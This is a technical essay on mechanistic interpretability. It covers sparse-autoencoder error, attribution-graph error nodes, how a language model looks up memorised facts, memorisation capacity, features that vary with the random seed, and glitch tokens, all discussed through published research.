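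Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" more broadly than Olah, for everything an SAE fails to explain. To test whether this error has a pattern, they looked for a matrix B that predicts the error e from the activation x. They fitted B to 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The prediction Bx is the linear part of the error, and e − Bx is the nonlinear part.

A linear function of the activation x accounted for between 15 and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar formula predicted 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Noise unrelated to x would not have been predictable from it. Missing features would produce a pattern like this. If an SAE has no feature for some direction, the error contains x's component in that direction, which is a linear function of x.

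The two parts behave differently as SAEs grow:

| | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|
| Size in larger SAEs with equally few active features | Shrinks | Roughly constant in middle layers, falls somewhat in others |
| Variance unexplained by a new SAE trained on this part | 54% | 59% |
| Effect on the model's loss | Roughly in proportion to its size | Roughly in proportion to its size |

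The linear part therefore seems to contain many features that larger SAEs learn. This is evidence that the linear part is largely a provisional gap, although the fitted curve suggests that some of it would remain even in very large SAEs.

The nonlinear part is harder to interpret. In the middle layers it stayed about the same over several orders of magnitude of SAE size, so Engels and colleagues expect it to persist in larger SAEs. But the evidence that it differs in kind from the linear part is modest, since new SAEs did only five percentage points worse on it.

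The SAE itself may produce some of this error. The journal version, *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, postulates a new type of "introduced error" in its abstract. For example, suppose an SAE keeps only the 60 strongest features. It leaves out the 61st entirely until that feature overtakes the 60th, and then includes it at full strength. This causes a jump in the error that a linear formula can't reproduce.

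Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the nonlinear part of the error by choosing the strengths with a slower, more accurate procedure. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They had more success predicting it from the SAE features of earlier parts of the model, each of which accounted for 4 to 14% of it. Most of the nonlinear error therefore can't yet be traced to known features.

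### Whether the errors are unusually harmful

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. He reported that the reconstructions typically changed the next-token probabilities two to four and a half times as much, which suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the model uses.

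Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that comparing SAE errors with changes in random directions was misleading. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Random directions don't reflect this, and the model is less sensitive to them. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the original activation the same distance in the direction of the difference between two activations from other texts. These more realistic changes did roughly as much damage as the SAE errors, though the match varied from layer to layer.

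Most of the anomaly therefore came from the baseline, and researchers don't need a special mechanism to explain it. The errors still do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size.

A small error also doesn't guarantee that the features are a sufficient description. When researchers gradually change a real activation in GPT-2, the output hardly changes at first, and this flat region is called a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes artificial activations built by adding SAE features together. Even those that imitated the statistics and geometry of real combinations lacked these plateaus. The model's output seems to depend on how features are combined, which a list of features doesn't capture.

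### Error nodes

Since 2025, researchers have used related methods to trace how features produce an output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder uses a few active features to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later MLPs. For a given prompt, the researchers then drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose arrows show how strongly one node affects another.

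Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". To check this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

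The transcoder is only approximate. With 30 million features, it had an average error of 21.7% for Haiku. For a smaller model with 18 layers, 10 million features reduced the error to about 11.5%, but the transcoder version still gave the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts where the original was wrong or very confident.)

To make the graph match the original model exactly, the researchers add error nodes, which stand for the parts of the MLP outputs that the transcoder misses. These nodes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is complete. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no incoming arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues write that they "pop out of nowhere", and in Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms they are black boxes.

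An error node helps to make up an MLP output, which is caused by the MLP's weights and inputs. The node looks like a brute fact because researchers draw the graph with no arrows leading to it, but the missing arrows aren't evidence for or against the existence of an explanation.

Error nodes sometimes hide the part of a computation that researchers most want to understand. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unlike most text.

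Error nodes can contain information about the task. *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a preliminary study from the AI Safety Camp research programme, examines how Gemma 2 2B picks a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The correct verb is "go" after "girls" and "goes" after "girl". When the researchers transplanted error nodes from the singular version into the plural one, or the other way round, the model shifted towards the other form. They suspected the errors contain intermediate steps of the computation spread over several layers, but they also thought the error term "might even be irreducible".

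The same study shows how an average can hide a gap. The researchers scored a circuit of about 1,000 nodes by

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m is the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, and "nothing" means that they ablated every node. The average was 0.83. But if the full model is unsure of the verb, the denominator is close to zero and F can be enormous. Once the researchers kept only the sentences where the model was confident, the average fell to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of them and failed almost completely on the rest.

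Attribution graphs also have gaps that no error node marks, because they take the original model's attention patterns as given. Suppose a story mentions visiting "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to this prediction. The model probably attended to the earlier "Sally" because it came right after "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show that reason. It is the most interesting part of the mechanism for this prompt, and even a transcoder with no error would leave it out.

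Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they find this hard to quantify. Even in those cases, they say, the account covers only a small fraction of the mechanism. The failures can be hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they examined, Haiku had features for a rhyming word before it began the line ending with that word, so it seemed to be planning the rhyme. In the other half, they didn't find such features, either because the transcoder lacked them or because Haiku hadn't planned a word.

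### The same activations, different features

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the SAE's seed. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than an older type did, even with equally few active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

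Two SAEs can break the same activation into different features without either being wrong. Suppose part of an activation is the point (3, 1) in a plane. One SAE has features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and gives them strengths of 3 and 1. Another has those directions turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and gives them strengths of 2.83 and 1.41. Each SAE uses two features and reconstructs the point exactly.

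There could still be a reason to prefer one pair. If most activations lay along (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first SAE would usually need only one feature. Later layers might also read the activation only along those directions. But if the activations are spread evenly around the plane and later layers treat all directions alike, neither pair is the true one. The SAE's seed would then explain the choice between them, but nothing at the algorithmic level would, just as nothing at that level explains how the neurons are numbered.

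Some of the disagreement seems to be of this kind. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of how the text was written. They differed from seed to seed, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space. The seed therefore often affects how an SAE divides up a region rather than which regions it finds.

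Some disagreement may also arise because researchers stop training too early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports an experiment on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. According to its abstract, reconstruction error stopped falling within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at 0.73 on a scale where identical lists score 1 and random ones about 0.3. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* warns that, with limited computing power, reconstruction can appear finished while SAEs with different seeds agree hardly more than by chance. More training might therefore raise Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but even in the small transformer it didn't produce full agreement.

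Researchers have not settled what this means for explanations in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability across random seeds as a failing of SAEs and the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

### Whether a better tool would leave nothing out

If an error changes when researchers change their tool, it is poor evidence of a brute fact about the network. But this doesn't show that a better tool would remove the error. Flat maps of the Earth show how the kind of error can depend on the tool even when some error is unavoidable. The Mercator projection makes Greenland look far too big, while an equal-area map gets its size right but distorts shapes. Carl Friedrich Gauss's work on curved surfaces implies that no flat map can avoid distortion altogether.

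SAEs would be in a similar position if Gao's team was right that activations contain noise. An activation with three numbers can be pictured as a point in a room. If an SAE can use only one feature at a time, each feature covers one line from the centre of the room. As features are added, the nearest line gets closer to each point, but any finite number of lines still misses almost every point, which leaves an error. The same is true of an SAE with 60 active features in thousands of dimensions, where the error also shrinks far more slowly as features are added.

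Such a component would have no exact explanation as a short sum of features, but it might have a short explanation of another kind. For example, networks that do modular addition place numbers on circles. A circle is simple to describe, but a list of separate directions is a clumsy way to describe it. Engels and others have found circular features in large language models too.

Reducing the error can make an explanation worse in other ways. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature responded to only some of the contexts that call for the word. Larger transcoders had smaller errors, but their features were even more specific. A researcher using one would leave less activity unexplained but have more separate features to understand.

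Ameisen and colleagues made a similar trade-off when they let features span several layers. On a prompt that drew an analogy between capitals and countries, separate transcoders for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly strengthening each other. The cross-layer transcoder merged the repeated features into single ones, which made the graph much easier to read but hid the interaction. If the interaction occurs in the original model, the simpler graph misdescribes that model. They add that a transcoder could have no error on its training text and still compute its answers differently from the model.

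Other researchers are trying to decompose a network's weights instead of its activations. If the pieces have to add up exactly to the original weights, there is no separate error term. But any part of the weights that nobody can explain would still be in one or more of the pieces.

Researchers would need more direct evidence to decide whether the nonlinear error is a gap. Restoring it to the reconstruction recovers some of the model's lost performance, but this doesn't show that the error contains undiscovered features. Restoring it would help just as much if the SAE had introduced the error, because doing so would undo the SAE's mistake.

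## Facts a model has memorised

Nobody could work out from general rules about names that Michael Jordan played basketball. A language model that gives this answer must have stored it during training, and may have no algorithm for producing it except looking it up. A team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how one model looks up such facts, and mostly failed. They then argued that there may be no meaningful steps to find. Their argument is convincing about the facts themselves but weaker about how a network stores and reads them.

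### From a name to a sport

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied Pythia 2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. Their prompts gave a golfer and his sport as an example, then named another athlete and left the sport blank. They used 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football, and kept only those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. This filter probably let in some lucky guesses, as they acknowledge.

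The Google DeepMind team simplified the model's method to three stages:

1. **Joining the name.** Attention heads in the first two layers bring the first name to the position of the surname. For names of two tokens, the result is close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname.
2. **Lookup.** The MLPs in layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons, turn this sum into activations from which a linear formula can read the sport.
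3. **Extraction.** Later attention heads, above all head 16.20, carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

When the team replaced the whole extraction stage with a formula derived from the weights of head 16.20, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. With the earlier stages simplified too, the model still got 85% right, or up to 94% if the lookup included more layers. The lookup also worked when the name stood alone, with no question about sport. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied extraction in more detail and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer, so the lookup is the part that remains unexplained.

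A linear formula couldn't do the lookup. If each full name is represented as the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, then "Michael Jordan" plus "Tim Duncan" equals "Michael Duncan" plus "Tim Jordan". Any linear formula that scores both real players highly for basketball must also give a high score to at least one of the invented names. Something in the MLPs has to respond to the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan".

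The simplest idea was that single neurons detect such combinations directly and then write everything the model has stored about the person. Google DeepMind's researchers tested this in three ways:

- If it were true, the five MLPs would work independently of one another. But cutting the paths between them made the predictions clearly worse.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly unrelated to those that mattered for another.
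- A neuron's own nonlinear step should create its response to the combination. The researchers measured that response by E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael Smith) − E(Keith Jordan) + E(Keith Smith), where E is the activation, averaged over many alternative names. It is zero if the two names simply add up, and positive if the neuron needs both. In the typical neuron, only about 23% of it came from the neuron's own nonlinear step, so earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

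The other idea came from hashing, a programming technique that scrambles inputs so that similar ones no longer resemble each other. The early layers might scramble the names, so that "Michael Jordan" is no more like "Michael Smith" than like anyone else, and later layers might extract the sport from the result. The strict version of this idea also failed. If the early layers only scrambled names, the sport would stay hidden until the later layers extracted it, but a linear formula's ability to recover the sport improved from layer to layer. Scrambling alone would also treat famous and invented names alike, yet the MLPs gave larger outputs for names the model had learned. A looser version may still be right, because most of the MLPs did largely break up the sum of the two names, but the team found it very hard to test.

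They also found a neuron in layer 5 that responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", and finding it didn't reveal how the rest of the lookup works.

### Why the steps may have no meaning

Google DeepMind's argument about this failure starts from two kinds of feature. A macrofeature is shared by many inputs and could help with new ones, such as a vertical edge in a photograph. A microfeature picks out one input or a few closely related ones, such as being Michael Jordan. In pure memorisation, the examples a network has learned don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. So no macrofeature available before the lookup can help to find the answer, because otherwise the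 task would not be pure memorisation.

A neuron in the middle of such a lookup can therefore represent only irrelevant macrofeatures, such as the first name "George", or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. We can describe it exactly as "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge + …", but this just lists its values. Any neuron in a network with finitely many inputs can be described this way. A neuron that detects edges also has a better description, but the team argues that in pure memorisation the list is the only description.

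They admit that the sports task isn't quite pure memorisation. The last part of a surname helps a little to predict the sport, and the name's cultural origin may help too. They compare such tasks with English plurals, where adding "s" works for most nouns but exceptions like "children" have to be memorised. A circuit could then have meaningful steps for the rule but not for the exceptions.

### The length of the list

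We can also calculate how much there is to memorise. Suppose someone assigns N athletes to three sports at random. There are 3^N possible assignments, so specifying one exactly takes about log₂(3^N) = N × log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585N bits on average. For 1,500 athletes, that is about 2,380 bits, or 300 bytes. An efficiently coded list of the sports, in alphabetical order of the athletes' names, is already that short, so we can't expect any exact explanation of who plays what to be shorter.

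The real figure is lower, because the sports aren't equally common and the names contain clues. If half the athletes played baseball, 30% basketball and 20% football, the list would need about 2,230 bits. An explanation that is allowed to get 14% of the athletes wrong could be much shorter, though it would still have to contain most of the list. According to Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, it would need about 1,290 bits if the three sports were equally common.

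The list is still tiny compared with the five MLPs, which have more than 250 million weights, so it describes their behaviour on this task very concisely. But it lacks explanatory faithfulness, because it gives the network's answers without the steps that produce them.

Content can be arbitrary even when the mechanism for reading it is simple. In a printed telephone directory, for example, nobody can deduce a person's number from their name, and no summary could replace the numbers. Yet one sentence explains how to use the directory: the names are in alphabetical order, with each number next to its name.

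The content of Pythia's table is relatively brute, because no account of the network's algorithm explains why Jordan goes with basketball and not with baseball. He goes with basketball because he played it, people wrote about it, and some of what they wrote was in the training data. The mechanism that layers 2 to 6 use to get from a name to a sport is also part of the residue, but it may be a provisional gap, because the counting argument doesn't limit how short an explanation of it can be.

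The argument from macrofeatures doesn't settle that question either, because a step can have a meaning within a procedure without describing the athlete. For example, a program might turn each name into a slot number and then look in that slot. The number is arbitrary as a fact about Michael Jordan, but a programmer can easily understand why the program computes it. Google DeepMind's team allows for this, suggesting, for example, that each neuron weakly predicts the sport and the network adds up the predictions. They worry that whenever such a hypothesis fails, there are many similar ones to try next and no efficient way to search them.

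### Networks trained on random answers

Researchers can isolate memorisation by choosing the answers at random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to every training image in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned all the labels. It used the same training settings as with the true labels and took only moderately longer to train. It classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, compared with 86% when trained on the true labels. The random labels for the 50,000 training images amount to about 166,000 bits.

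Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one layer of neurons can fit any labels whatever, using 2n + d weights for n examples of d numbers each. Their construction has a mechanism that is easy to follow:

1. Multiply each example by a fixed vector to get a single number z, chosen so that no two examples have the same z. Put the examples in order of z.
2. Give neuron j the activation ReLU(z − bⱼ), and place each threshold bⱼ just below the z of example j. Example 1 then activates only neuron 1, example 2 activates neurons 1 and 2, and so on.
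3. Set the output weights one at a time. The first makes example 1 come out right. The second corrects example 2 and can't disturb example 1, because neuron 2 is silent there.

Suppose three examples have z = 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The output weights are then 2, −6 and 10. These weights have no significance beyond the labels they reproduce, but it is easy to see how the network works. A mechanism can therefore be explained even when its content is arbitrary. Gradient descent, however, need not produce such a tidy construction.

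*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) shows that the weights a network learns from random labels line up with the main directions in which the images vary. This helps explain why training on random labels first can sometimes make real labels easier to learn. But the alignment comes from the images, so it doesn't explain how the network finds a particular label.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that interpretability should explain how networks generalise. They note that models trained on randomised data may never generalise, so on their view such models may leave researchers little of interest to explain. That seems right about the random labels, but such a model still gets from an image to a label by some series of steps, which a mechanistic explanation can reasonably describe.

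### How much a network can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much arbitrary content language models can store. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, using a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. After training, they calculated how many bits someone would still need to write down the sequences with the help of the model's predictions. The reduction is the amount memorised:

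memorised = 704 × number of sequences − bits still needed.

With more sequences, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. This is a lower bound on what the models can store, since gradient descent may not find the best weights. The number also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on another family of transformers, which stored only about 0.78 bits per weight.

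At 3.6 bits per weight, the sports of 1,500 athletes would fill about 660 weights. The five MLPs have several hundred thousand times as many weights and must store a great deal besides sports, which may be one reason the table was so hard to trace.

Morris and colleagues also found that using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Most of the detail in the weights therefore seems to store no content, and many different settings of the weights could presumably hold the same list. Someone with the complete list would still know little about the weights, so measuring capacity doesn't show how the weights store the list.

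### General schemes for storing facts

More recent work has produced mechanisms that store arbitrary facts efficiently. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a recipe for writing an MLP's weights directly, without gradient descent. A fact consists of a key vector k, such as a name, and an answer vector v:

1. Multiply the key by two fixed tables of random numbers, A and G, and multiply the two results entry by entry. Call the resulting pattern φ(k).
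2. Build the output weights by adding up v φ(k)ᵀ for all the facts.
3. To look up z, multiply the output weights by φ(z). This gives the sum of all the stored answers, each weighted by φ(k)·φ(z), which is roughly proportional to (k·z)².

The lookup retrieves every answer at once but gives much more weight to those whose keys resemble z. If all keys have length 1, the matching key has a weight of 1, and a key with k·z = 0.1 has only 0.01. The small unwanted contributions still add up, and for evenly spread keys and answers, they grow roughly as √(F log F ÷ md), where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons and d the length of a key. The lookup works as long as they stay well below the contribution of the right answer. The number of facts it can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, which is about the best that the counting argument allows.

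In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers trained a small transformer around an MLP that stored one set of made-up facts, then replaced the MLP with one that stored a different set. The transformer could give the new answers without retraining, so the way it read facts from the MLP didn't depend on which facts were stored there. To make this work, however, they had to change the usual design, for instance by removing the connections that let information bypass the MLP. Garcia and colleagues edited facts by similar swaps and scored nearly perfectly, while earlier editing methods fell to about 30% when changing a tenth of the facts.

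They also prove that one can rewrite any MLP as a memory of this general type, with a suitable measure of similarity between keys. The proof uses only algebra, so it applies just as well to an MLP that adds numbers, or to one with random weights. It therefore isn't evidence that training produced a scheme for storing facts, and it doesn't supply the missing explanation of Pythia's lookup. It also requires at least as many stored examples as neurons, and the 1,500 athletes are far fewer than the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of Pythia's MLPs.

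Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* looks for memorised content in weights that came from ordinary training. It starts from the idea that changing weights used for one memorised item affects the loss on very few examples, whereas changing a shared mechanism affects many. Directions in weight space along which the average loss hardly changes should therefore contain mostly memorised or rarely used material, and the researchers edit the weights on this basis to suppress memorisation. Their method helps locate this material but doesn't explain how the network retrieves it.

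The newer work shows that a network can store unrelated facts by a scheme that people understand, so Google DeepMind's failure to explain Pythia's mechanism in 2023 is weak evidence that no explanation exists. But nobody has shown that Pythia uses such a scheme, and the constructed MLPs still don't match the capacity of trained ones, which suggests that training produces a different scheme, or at least a better-tuned one. A good test of a proposed scheme would be to use it to calculate which of Pythia's weights to change so that the model classifies one basketball player as a baseball player, and to predict which other athletes the change would affect.

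## Differences that come from the random seed

Some details of a network are arbitrary because of its training data, like the facts that Pythia memorised, and others because of the random weights it started with. Because the neurons in a layer are interchangeable, only the starting weights can explain why a feature is in one neuron and not another. Sometimes they also explain which features share a neuron, or which layer does a particular job.

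A layer of n neurons has n! possible orders, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) multiplies these numbers over all the layers to count the equivalent versions of a network. The 512 neurons in the MLP that Nanda's team studied have about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, and the network adds modulo 113 equally well with any of them.

### A race between two neurons

Suppose that neurons A and B could both come to represent open brackets, and that their weights for this feature start at 0.02 and 0.01. Training favours representing the feature at full strength, which here means that the squares of the two weights add up to 1. A small penalty also pushes each weight towards zero. Each weight w then changes at the rate

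(1 − w_A² − w_B²) · w − 0.005.

The first term makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, and the growth slows as the feature approaches full strength. The race goes like this:

1. At the start, A's weight grows at a rate of about 0.015 and B's at about 0.005.
2. After about six units of time, the feature is almost at full strength. A's weight is roughly 0.94 and B's is roughly 0.32.
3. Growth has nearly stopped, but the penalty still takes 0.005 from each weight per unit of time. B's growth no longer makes up for this, so its weight falls to zero, while A's settles at about 0.997.

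If we swap the two starting weights, B ends up representing the feature instead, because the same formula applies to both neurons. Without the penalty, the weights would keep their ratio of two to one and end at about 0.89 and 0.45, so the neurons would share the feature. The penalty therefore explains why only one neuron represents the feature, and the starting weights explain which one.

### Two features in one neuron

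This formula is a simplified version of one that Victor Lecomte and colleagues used to study polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation for such neurons is that a network has more features than neurons, so some features have to share. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte's team argues that features can also share a neuron by accident, even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. If one neuron happens to start with the largest weight for both dogs and aeroplanes, it may end up representing both.

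With m neurons, two given features have a 1/m chance of starting out strongest in the same neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of these collisions is n(n − 1)/(2m), or about n²/(2m). For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is about eight collisions, even though there are sixteen neurons per feature. The same reasoning explains why two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

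In Lecomte's model, only about half of these collisions last. If the neuron has a positive weight for dogs and a negative one for aeroplanes, the final ReLU removes the interference between them, and the neuron can continue to represent both. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere with each other, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about n²/4m. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, describes an experiment with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The results fit this formula fairly well. It predicts 64 shared neurons in the smallest network and four in the largest. Adding neurons is an inefficient way to prevent sharing, since the prediction falls below one only with more than 16,384 neurons.

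Every input in the experiment contained exactly one feature, which favoured sharing neurons between features. In the discussion below the report, a reader predicted that shared neurons would probably disappear if features often occurred together. Lecomte's team agreed that the result depends on this assumption of one feature per input, but thought it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely occur together. The experiment also used a type of penalty that is uncommon in practice, though the team later found that noise can have a similar effect.

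*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that Lecomte's team established the mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models. It adds that seeing features share a neuron isn't enough to tell us why they do. Nobody knows how much of the sharing in large models is accidental. Retraining with different seeds would help explain a particular pair. The seed couldn't explain why dogs and aeroplanes shared a neuron if they did so for every seed, but it probably would if the pairs changed from seed to seed, even if a shortage of neurons forced some features to share.

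### What recurs when the seed changes

Researchers train a network from several different seeds to see how much of it depends on the seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons, and counted a neuron as universal if the average excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines where to set the threshold.

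The universal neurons are often easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responds to that letter and to tokens beginning with it. Another neuron responds when the previous token contains a comma. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that such neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that ablating them raises the loss significantly.

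Two models could still represent the same features in their other neurons but spread them over those neurons differently, much as SAEs with different seeds divide up the same region of activation space differently. Gurnee's team also found a coarser pattern in all five GPT-2 medium models. Neurons that raise the logits of related tokens become more common after the halfway point, and then neurons that lower them become much more common at the very end.

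Attention heads also vary with the seed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 types of GPT-like model, most of them 50 times. They compared attention patterns to match each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity in one eight-layer model was about 1.0 in layer 1 but 0.70 in layer 5. The residual stream, the running total that passes between layers, was more stable than the heads, and weight decay made the heads more alike across seeds. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more than the stable ones, so researchers can't assume that what varies with the seed is unimportant.

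The seed can even determine which circuit a network uses. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), researchers trained a small transformer with thousands of seeds on a task that three different circuits could solve, and studied how the starting weights affected which one it learned. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that, among networks trained to process nested brackets, one seed produced a network that relied on attention in layer 0 instead of layer 1 but reached comparable accuracy. Layers aren't interchangeable the way neurons are, so symmetry doesn't rule out a functional reason for the difference. But if both circuits work equally well, it is hard to see what that reason could be.

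Models with different seeds also make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the models' predictions first became more alike during training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. The models agreed more on common words and function words than on rare words and content words.

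### Tokens that training hardly touched

The starting weights usually affect a network by shaping what it learns, but for some tokens they remain almost unchanged after training. Developers build a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, often from a smaller sample of text. The usual method repeatedly merges character sequences that often occur next to each other. If a string is common in the sample but missing from the model's training text, the model has a token for it but never learns how to use it.

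Some tokens, called glitch tokens, can make a model produce garbled or unrelated text. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a username. A researcher who studied only the finished model might have taken these effects for brute facts.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, trace glitch tokens to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. A model has a vector for each token it reads. In models that use separate tables to read and score tokens, the loss changes this vector only when the token occurs in the training text. If the token never occurs, its vector stays near its small random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if there is weight decay. Later layers then receive an input they were not trained to handle.

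Land and Bartolo tested this on OLMo, a model whose training text is public. Their measures, computed from the vectors alone, closely tracked how often each token occurred in that text, from the rarest to the most common. They also tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens in many models, using prompts that would make a model repeat a normal token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

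| Model | Tokeniser | Tokeniser's text and model's training text | Under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | Fairly similar | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | Less similar | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | The same dataset | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo 7B | GPT-NeoX | Different | 178 of 993 |

With both tokenisers, the number of under-trained tokens rises when the training text is less like the text used to build the tokeniser, though the models also differ in other ways. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. *MUTANT* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison between two tokenisers built from the same text, one of which could use multi-word tokens for the last 10% of its vocabulary. The model with that tokeniser had far fewer under-trained tokens.

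Some strange tokens have a different origin. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes some clusters of offensive vocabulary in a Qwen model to words that occurred too often in training, rather than too rarely.

The explanation of glitch tokens doesn't depend on a particular seed. Anyone can predict which tokens will cause trouble before a model is trained by comparing the text used to build its tokenizer with the text it will be trained on. The seed explains only the direction of an untrained token's vector, and even that may not matter if weight decay has shrunk the vector to almost nothing.

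### Why this neuron and not that one

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?", and that the answer depends on the alternative. A drought may explain why India had a famine in one year rather than in other years. If other countries had a drought too, it doesn't explain why India had a famine and they didn't, but India's failure to store food might. Lipton thinks we explain a contrast by finding a cause in one case that has no counterpart in the other.

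The brackets in the training text, the loss and the update rule all helped A become the bracket neuron. They don't explain why A rather than B became the bracket neuron, because B had the same text, loss and rule. But A started with a larger weight, and B did not. David Lewis proposed a looser test, in which a cause of A's success explains the contrast if it would not have been a cause of B's success. The updates to A's weights would pass this test, because B would have succeeded through updates to its own weights. Lipton's objection to Lewis applies here, since both neurons received updates based on the same text.

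Function does explain why neuron A represents open brackets rather than nothing, since tracking brackets helps to predict the text. So the same fact about a neuron can have a functional explanation when contrasted with one alternative but not with another.

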